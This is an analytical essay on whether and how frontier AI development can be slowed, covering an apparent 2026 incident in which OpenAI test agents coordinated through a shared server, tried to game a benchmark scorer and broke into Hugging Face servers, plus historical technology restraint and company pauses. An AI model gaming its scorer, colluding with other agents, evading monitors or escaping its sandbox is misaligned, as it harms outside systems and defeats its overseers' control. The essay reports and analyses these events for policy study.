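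Rules based on training compute show the risk of acting early. Some governments impose duties on developers whose models used more than a set amount of computation in training. Developers have since improved their models by letting them use more computation when answering questions, and the thresholds don't count that computation.

The report by Bengio and colleagues also shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. It found that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, and that AI systems were not yet capable of escaping everyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was able to stop them, so the attack doesn't refute that judgement. But a minister who read the report that month would have been learning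 about systems at least seven months old.

Whether waiting makes sense depends largely on when the proof would arrive. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit, a disaster would cost 20, and there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. Acting now costs 1. Waiting costs nothing if the danger is imaginary. If it is real, waiting costs 1 when the proof arrives in time for the precaution, and 20 when it arrives too late. If *q* is the chance that it arrives too late, the expected cost of waiting is

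0.1 × [(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 20] = 0.1 × (1 + 19*q*).

This is less than 1 as long as *q* is below about 47%. With these invented figures, a government should wait if the proof is roughly more likely than not to come in time. Acting early makes more sense if progress is faster, because the proof is then more likely to come late, or if the disaster would be irreversible, because the harm would then be far greater than 20. A precaution that may not work, or that would be hard to repeal, strengthens the case for waiting.

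Governments can reduce the dilemma by starting with measures that produce evidence. China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce some, including safety tests, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. But evidence helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, most of which had to work alone and without internet access. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on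 an internal research model.

Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another on a shared server. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They had already worked out the hidden codes, but believed the scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their results.

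The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. A few refused to take part or tried to stop it, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had already been using the board for at least four hours joined in. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI gives most of the other dates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*.

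| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board, and others using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but staff on duty let the test continue |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI repairs the server, which deletes the messages, and agents set up a new board |
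| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack nine days after the attack began, and about eight weeks after its staff noticed the first signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and names four patterns of behaviour that contributed to it: cheating to get a higher score, refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals.

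Opacity clearly played a part. While OpenAI was training the research model, its agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI discovered the trend only when it looked back after the attack. The attack also took time to explain. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for the answers to the test, but a month later Wijk and colleagues concluded that finding out about the scorer had mattered more. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

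The agents also acted much faster than people. More than 50 of them joined the July message board within hours of its first message, and hundreds turned to Hugging Face after one found a way in. But rapid progress in AI capabilities does not explain why OpenAI's staff failed to follow up on warnings that were weeks old. Neither investigation shows that AI-run research led to the attack.

The evidence for competition is weakest. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that the company left out safeguards to keep up with a rival. OpenAI says it ran the tests with fewer safeguards to find out what its models could do. Haste may have contributed to the decision to resume testing within days of the July repair, but that is a guess. OpenAI later paused part of its training, at what it describes as significant cost, so competition did not prevent restraint once the harm was public.

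### Was it ordinary negligence?

Alberto says the 2026 hacks might show that AI is uncontrollable, or merely that the whole industry was negligent, but doesn't choose between the two. There is good evidence of negligence. OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT made a model over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around it.

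Other people's mistakes also helped the agents. On their way to Hugging Face, the agents used a service that ran on Modal, a cloud computing company. Willison (2026) quotes Modal's technology chief, who told Reuters that a customer had left the service open to anyone on the internet. Ordinary security work can fix that kind of mistake. OpenAI has also changed its rules so that, after the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

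These measures would probably have prevented the July attack, but they may not be enough to prevent later ones. If only a hundredth as many agents had joined the attack, there would still have been seven, and it took only one to start the message board. Seven might have achieved nothing, since much of the agents' success came from working together. The agents also combined previously unknown security flaws to escape an environment that OpenAI had tested. And monitoring works only while a model's reasoning reveals what it is doing, and the reasoning of OpenAI's next model, Astra, already revealed less.

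Negligence at one company also doesn't explain why the problem was so widespread. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. According to The Decoder, METR had recorded dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. The common cause could be competition, if every developer was in too much of a hurry to secure its tests, or inexperience, since nobody had needed to contain agents this capable before. METR has called for independent investigations into how training and working conditions lead to such behaviour, which could help distinguish between these explanations.

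If inexperience was the main cause of the incidents, they should become rarer as companies learn, even while their models improve. If the main cause was competition, companies will keep falling behind on safeguards they know how to build. Either way, good engineering at the leading companies will not be enough for long. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can choose not to monitor it.

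## Whether other technologies have been held back

OpenAI expects many other developers to match its models soon, so keeping AI under control may eventually mean holding back the technology, whoever owns it. Many people think this is impossible because they believe useful technologies arrive whether anyone wants them or not. An ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston calls this argument misleading in Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* and describes it as the newest version of an old idea, technological determinism.

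Strong technological determinism is the view that technology develops along its own path and dictates how people live, which rules out restraint. The weak form is that technology limits a society's choices and favours some of them over others, so restraint is not ruled out.

### Does technology follow its own path?

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that technologies arrive in a roughly fixed order, with steam mills after hand mills and nuclear power after electricity. As evidence, he noted that several people often invent the same thing at about the same time, that most inventions are small steps beyond earlier ones, and that scientists can often predict roughly what will be possible decades ahead. He explained the order by what people knew and what they could make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam engine in antiquity, but only as a toy, because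 a useful one required workshops that could fit a piston closely to a cylinder. Similarly, researchers knew the basic method for training neural networks in the 1980s but lacked the chips to get much out of it.

A fixed order of invention doesn't settle when a technology arrives or what people use it for. Heilbroner says manufacturing with interchangeable parts didn't catch on in France and England because there was little government or market interest in it. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He thought technology seems to run by itself mainly when markets have set it loose and the means of controlling it are "still rudimentary". If he is right, people could regain control by building stronger institutions.

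The political theorist Langdon Winner preferred the word "drift". In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he cites Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland who began using snowmobiles in the 1960s. Snowmobiles made the yearly roundup much faster, so herders stopped spending the winter close to their animals, and tame reindeer went wild. The herds shrank, possibly because being chased by snowmobiles strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford the machines and gave up herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal. Nobody had chosen this result, although the herders had chosen to use snowmobiles.

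Winner adds that people usually organise only once they know that something threatens them, and by then the change may be irreversible. He doubts that more research and better-informed interest groups would solve the problem. But he also points out that writers since Solon of Athens have warned that nobody can foresee all the results of an action. Unforeseen results alone can't mean a loss of control, or people would never have controlled anything. A government can steer a technology without foreseeing everything, as long as it can still correct its mistakes.

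Correcting mistakes gets harder as a technology grows. The historian Thomas Hughes called this "momentum", a concept the philosopher Andrew Feenberg explains in *Momentum*. As a large system such as an electricity grid grows, people build equipment and develop skills and habits that fit its early design, so changing direction becomes expensive. After Americans adopted the car, they built distant suburbs and dismantled their public transport, so they could not easily go back. AI is gaining momentum through its data centres, loans and electricity contracts.

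Hughes thought people could control technology despite its momentum. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, published in American Heritage, he calls technology tamable and recalls that small-town councils in Victorian England stopped electrification for many years. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, by Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, extends his theory to mature systems, which people can still contest and rebuild, and which sometimes decline.

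### When competition leaves room for choice

Allan Dafoe, who co-wrote *Safety Not Guaranteed*, proposed in 2015 that military and economic competition pushes technology along a fixed path. States and companies that reject a useful technology eventually have to adopt it or lose out to rivals that have. People may choose freely at every step, but competition keeps some of their choices from lasting.

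How much choice matters therefore depends mainly on the scale of time and place. Over ten years in one town, councillors and engineers make decisions that could have gone the other way, but over two centuries nearly all countries have adopted the same machines. The English councils held up electrification for years, yet all their towns have electricity today.

Dafoe's mechanism also implies that people have more choice when competition is weak, when a technology gives its users little advantage, or when all the competitors abstain together. Japan's rulers kept out most foreign trade and technology for two centuries while no stronger power challenged them. After American warships arrived in 1853, the country industrialised within decades. For AI, even a temporary delay could be valuable, because ten years, though short in historical terms, might be enough for researchers to learn how to control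 the systems they build.

### Research that scientists agreed to limit

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine genes from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to stop certain experiments. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, this was the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and everyone observed it. In February 1975, 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, that the work should resume under strict guidelines.

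The pause lasted about seven months. The technology was only a few years old, as Katja Grace notes in her study of the conference, and nobody yet had a product to sell. Most American laboratories relied on government grants, which they could lose by ignoring the guidelines. Scientists also had a safer way to continue, using sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. The people who called for the pause also had to stop work themselves. The 2023 open letter asked AI developers for a pause of similar length, but the heads of the leading companies did not sign it.

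Human reproductive cloning has been held back for much longer. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, dozens of countries banned the cloning of people. No one has shown that they have cloned a baby, though Chinese researchers cloned monkeys by a similar method in 2018. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, so almost everyone could see the danger to a child. Few people would gain from cloning, and infertile couples have other ways to become parents.

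Altering human embryos met with similar disapproval, but it took only one scientist to do it. In November 2018 He Jiankui, working in China, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. After the births, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, which may have deterred others.

### Weapons

President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. The country gave up little by doing so, since it had nuclear weapons and germs are hard to aim. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons, took effect in 1975. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the violation only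 in 1992.

The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections, and a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. As in a stag hunt, a state that would give up the weapons if its rival did may still cheat when it can't check whether the rival has.

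Countries have partly succeeded in holding back nuclear weapons, even though the weapons give their owners a large advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are hard to hide. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections. Several countries that could have built a bomb relied instead on America's promise to defend them, and South Africa dismantled the six it had. But the United States and the Soviet Union kept racing each other, and the world's stockpile reached roughly 70,000 warheads in the 1980s before it fell.

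Governments first banned the nuclear tests they could detect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They couldn't agree on inspections to distinguish small underground explosions from earthquakes, so they left underground tests out of the treaty and conducted hundreds more. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never taken effect, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2024. Seismic stations would probably detect a secret test, and the older nuclear powers can use computer simulations and the results of their earlier tests instead of testing again.

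### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Companies used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to halve production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later agreed to end it. Every country has since joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it controls.

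A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and a fund paid poorer countries to switch. Governments therefore had less to gain by staying out than by breaking most other environmental agreements.

Cheating still occurred, but scientists detected it. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Air measurements pointed to eastern China as a major source, and emissions fell after the authorities there took action. Governments had also signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had fully established that CFCs caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Countries can evidently agree to act without full agreement on the harm if acting is cheap enough.

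### Resisting valuable technologies

People might hold back only technologies that nobody wants very much. To find stronger examples, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three such cases that the group has investigated.

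| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements |
| Infecting volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives | Ethics boards and medical norms |

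These sums are large even by the standards of AI, but it is unclear who could have collected them. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. A cooler planet would benefit billions of people who never paid for it, and a vaccine maker might not have earned much more by finishing two months sooner. AI developers, by contrast, can charge for a better model as soon as they release it.

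According to AI Impacts, regulators also had a reason to refuse approval, since people blame officials who approve something harmful but rarely blame those who block something useful. An agency with the power to approve AI models might become equally cautious.

Restricting the use of a technology can also slow its development. American nuclear plants were getting cheaper until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to reduce the number built. Builders had fewer chances to learn, and plants stayed expensive. AI developers depend less on public use, though they would still need their customers' money.

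Nuclear power also shows that people can stop a technology without improving it. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 was a good reason to build safer reactors, but much of the public concluded that there should be no reactors at all. Italians voted against nuclear power the next year. A politician who hopes an AI accident will lead to sensible safety rules might get a ban on harmless uses, or rules that don't address the danger.

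Restraint that rests on a taboo can also end quickly. Climate scientists largely avoided researching geoengineering until 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years the number of papers on it had grown more than twentyfold. Silence among researchers could no longer hold AI back, since many people have already built careers on it.

### Famous cases may mislead

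People tend to write about restraint when it succeeds or when somebody breaks it dramatically. Suppose societies tried to hold back 200 technologies and succeeded with 20. If historians study three quarters of the successes and one in twenty of the failures, their sample will contain 15 successes and 9 failures, which is a success rate of about 63% when the true rate is 10%.

AI Impacts collects cases of resistance, so its list can show that resistance is possible but not how often it works. A fairer sample would also include failed attempts that have been forgotten. In 1899, for example, governments meeting at The Hague agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons and a ban on shells designed to spread poison gas. In the First World War, bombing from the air became routine and armies used gas on a huge scale.

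The known cases may instead understate how often restraint succeeds, because scientists who quietly abandon a dangerous idea before anyone builds it may leave no record. The cases are therefore better evidence about which conditions help restraint than about how likely it is to succeed.

### How AI compares

| What helps restraint | A case that had it | A case that lacked it | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
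| Little to gain by defecting | Human cloning | Nuclear weapons | Unfavourable |
| Violations are easy to see | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere | Soviet biological weapons | Mixed |
| Few actors are capable | CFC production | Editing embryos | Favourable for now |
| A good substitute | CFCs | Nuclear weapons, for a state without strong allies | Mixed |
| Agreement on the harm | Human cloning | Nuclear power | Unfavourable |

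The private gain from AI is the biggest obstacle to holding it back. When AI Impacts compared its cases with AI, annual funding for AI was about $100 billion. In 2026, four American technology companies alone planned more than seven times that in capital spending. States also expect military advantages from AI. Countries have kept some restraint on nuclear weapons despite a strong motive to defect, but this took inspections, alliances and constant pressure.

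The small number of capable developers is more encouraging, but this advantage will shrink as open-weight models improve and training gets cheaper.

For AI, a possible substitute is what Aguirre calls "Tool AI", meaning systems that do useful work without combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. AlphaFold, a powerful narrow system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is an example. But a CFC substitute had only to keep food cold, whereas many companies want AI that can replace an employee, and a tool that needs an employee to operate it won't satisfy them.

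Governments and experts also disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Agreement alone would not be enough to hold the technology back. Governments almost universally condemned biological weapons, and the Soviet Union built them anyway because it could hide them.

### Chips as a point of control

Advanced AI chips, somewhat like nuclear fuel, come from factories that are hard to hide. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI processors. Aguirre argues that governments could therefore enforce limits through the supply chain. Developers would have to account for the computation they use, and features built into the chips would help enforce a cap on it. He does not estimate how much illicit training such a system would miss.

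Inspectors could find a large data centre by its size and electricity use, but they would still need to know what its chips were doing. AI Impacts notes that a centre training an AI model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. Somebody would also have to find the chips sold before any agreement.

Better software would gradually weaken a cap. Suppose a dangerous model takes a 100-megawatt data centre to train, and inspectors reliably find any centre above 1 megawatt. If the computation needed for the same model falls by a factor of three each year, as the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues implies, developers could train it undetected after about four years. At the tenfold rate they also mention, it would take two years. More efficient chips would shorten both periods. But a limit on chips would also slow software research.

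Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Centrifuges enrich uranium with a small fraction of the electricity that older plants used, which makes a plant easier to hide, and Pakistan used them to build its bomb. Inspections remained useful, but they had to change with the technology. Any AI agreement that relied on counting chips, including those that governments and companies are now discussing, would have to do the same.

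The danger determines how well such a system would have to work. AI Impacts points out that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with the amount people built, so two nuclear power stations are about twice as dangerous as one. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, catching nine violators out of ten would not be enough. But if the danger comes from millions of systems gradually taking over people's decisions, limits could still remove much of it even if some developers evaded them, as the ban on CFCs protected the ozone layer although some factories cheated.

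## What the attempts to slow AI in 2026 achieved

In the second half of 2026, AI companies, their employees and several politicians tried to influence the pace of AI development. If nobody can slow the process, a company would be able to slow its own work but not progress at the frontier. The year's events mostly fit that prediction, although the US government, which could have slowed all the American companies at once, never tried to.

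### The July letter and the August pauses

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,386 signatures. They warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a deliberate slowdown, because the world lacks them. The open letter of 2023 had asked companies to pause.

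Dean Ball, who signed the statement, says in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knows want to slow AI progress temporarily to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". On his account, they want to prevent an explosion and would accept further acceleration up to some limit.

The first pauses came in August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) for two weeks. The pause covered the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to OpenAI's post *Path to Astra*, the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities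 and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped releasing models for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both companies were making their training and tests more secure, which they had reason to do even if they did not want to slow frontier AI development.

### A proposal, a longer pause and an accord

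Amodei took up the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which he published on 12 September. He writes that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

He had changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

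Amodei's plan has three steps: AI companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Altman promised to match it. Demis Hassabis, who had handed over leadership of Google DeepMind the month before, replied that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

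On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but by November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so its customers waited only weeks for a newer model.

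Governments responded the same month. Axios reported that Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. After he met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". A Chinese state newspaper had called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back, but Beijing accepted the talks under the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. A reporting channel can help the two governments avoid misunderstandings after an accident, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

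On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI.

### The announcements of 30 November

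Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, differs from the earlier pauses because no accident prompted it. The company decided that its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to safety work. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal, and has dealt with more than 18,000 internal security flaws.

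If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in six weeks. Anthropic will make up some of that time, since its smaller research projects continue. The transfer of staff may slow the company more than the delay, because those employees will still be away from capability research when pretraining begins. Investors did not seem alarmed. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% that day, though they were recovering from a fall the week before.

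Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and thinks every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment.

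That day, by contrast, Google's Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had succeeded Hassabis, told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero", as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He said AI's help had led to recent improvements in Google's models and promised to keep people overseeing the process.

### Did rivals slow down too?

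| Restraint | Length | Known cost | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training (August) | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest run | No figure | Anthropic paused some of its own riskier training |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models (September) | Until it had new safeguards | "Real competitive cost", in OpenAI's words | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon days later |
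| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra (October) | Next version out by November | Sales it might have made | Google released more Gemini 4 models |
| Anthropic delays pretraining (November) | At least six weeks | Over 100 staff also moved to safety work | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

Google released four Gemini 4 models that autumn (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) and regained ground on OpenAI and Anthropic. In Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), Kavukcuoglu says people were ready to change platforms when they saw an alternative that worked better. A developer that holds back can therefore lose customers quickly. But Google announced Argon only five days after news of OpenAI's September pause, so it must have trained the model earlier. The releases show that Google did not slow down, but not that it sped up to take advantage of the pauses.

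Anthropic also kept releasing models, launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei called for slower progress. METR found that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, so the August restrictions evidently did not slow the company much.

OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards. A company in that position can't tell whether its restraint helps slow everyone down or just gives others time to catch up. Several of the proposals would give companies that information.

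### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator, such as a member of METR's staff, would have lasting access to a company, much like an employee's. Evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. If a company said it had stopped a training run, its rivals could rely on the evaluators to confirm it, which would give them the assurance that players in a stag hunt need.

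According to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*, Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI allows at least some form of them. But he says the evaluators are not getting the full employee-like access the companies promised, because the companies have trade secrets to protect and find such access expensive and annoying.

Evaluators with full access to a company may still be unable to make it fix the problems they find. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's review found that its own supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. In Amodei's plan, government agencies or licensed organisations would therefore also test models, and a regulator could block the dangerous ones. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, which would cover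 models like the one that hacked Medicare.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to build the next one. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait after training each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). This wait applies only to research on improving future models' capabilities.

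A simple calculation shows when such a rule would matter. Suppose building the next model takes *T* days with the old model's help, and the new model would make the work *s* times as fast. A developer that has to wait *W* days uses the old model until then. If *W* is shorter than *T*, the next model takes

*W* + (*T* − *W*)/*s* days.

The table shows the result when *T* is 120 days.

| Speedup from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
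|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 80 days | 85 days | 100 days | 110 days |
| 3 times | 40 days | 49 days | 80 days | 100 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

When new models speed up research only slightly, a two-week wait adds a few days to the time to the next model. If a new model made research ten times as fast, the same wait would double that time, and a 90-day wait would cancel most of the speedup. The rule therefore slows developers most when self-improvement is strongest, the situation Amodei wants to prevent.

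Critics think Amodei's proposal is too weak. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon, who leads research at the non-profit CivAI, told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. The table partly supports him. With a threefold speedup and a 60-day wait, the next model still arrives in 80 days instead of 120. If models kept improving, each round could start at a faster pace than the last.

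The rule would also be hard to define. A developer could improve a model in many small steps, none of which counted as a new model. Or it could say that a new model was only helping with safety research, even though much safety research also makes models more capable. Embedded evaluators might notice this, but only if they could see what the company's AI agents were doing each day.

### Measuring how capable a model has become

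Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would have to show at each threshold its model passed that it had adequate safeguards before going further. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This focus could matter in practice, because OpenAI found in its own tests that monitors learned less from Astra's written reasoning than from that of earlier models.

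To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*).

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as though it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ, and has begun to publish changes in its models' perplexity.

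Developers can measure perplexity during pretraining, before a model has learned to act as an agent, so a threshold could give early warning. But they would all have to measure it on the same text and keep that text out of their training data. Perplexity also misses much of what models learn in later training, just as limits on training compute don't cover the computation models use to answer questions.

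Perplexity also doesn't show how a model compares with people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people are worse at predicting the next word than even small language models, which were much less capable than people at almost everything else. The measure may help developers compare their models, but they can't use it to answer Altman's question of how much smarter than people AI should become.

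### Including China

Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment work, but by his estimate of the American lead, a slowdown without China could delay the frontier by only six to twelve months. Evaluators and waiting periods in the United States therefore can't provide that much time unless China also slows down or falls further behind.

He supports both approaches, calling for talks with China and backing three bills that would tighten export controls on chips and other advanced technology. Negotiators were trying to add the three bills to a defence bill before the end of the year. One of the three would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad. One way to track a chip is to have it reply to a signal from a server whose location is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be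 within 1,000 kilometres of the server.

Such a check could expose smuggling, but it wouldn't show what a chip was doing, and an agreement to slow AI development would depend on knowing that. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world still lacks the technical tools for a deliberate slowdown. Export controls may also conflict with such an agreement. They can increase the American lead, and with it the time available for safety work, but they make it easier for Beijing to dismiss a proposed slowdown as an attempt to keep China behind.

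Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, and that China would not advance the frontier much further if American companies stopped. If he is right, the United States could delay progress at the frontier for longer by itself. But American officials would have to rely on his judgement before they could test it.

### Regulatory capture, or too little regulation?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to protect itself from competitors. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a South Korean opinion piece, sets out his case. Sacks says Anthropic's lobbyists want safety rules to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training the leading models takes about a hundred times as many. He says a limit that low would cover many small companies, perhaps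 including a start-up that adapts someone else's open-weight model.

Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than small ones, so the choice of limit matters. But 10²⁵ calculations has a precedent in the EU's AI Act, which uses that figure to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, then in just over four years developers will be able to match today's best models with 10²⁵ calculations. A law could start with a higher limit and lower it over time, which would answer much of Sacks's objection.

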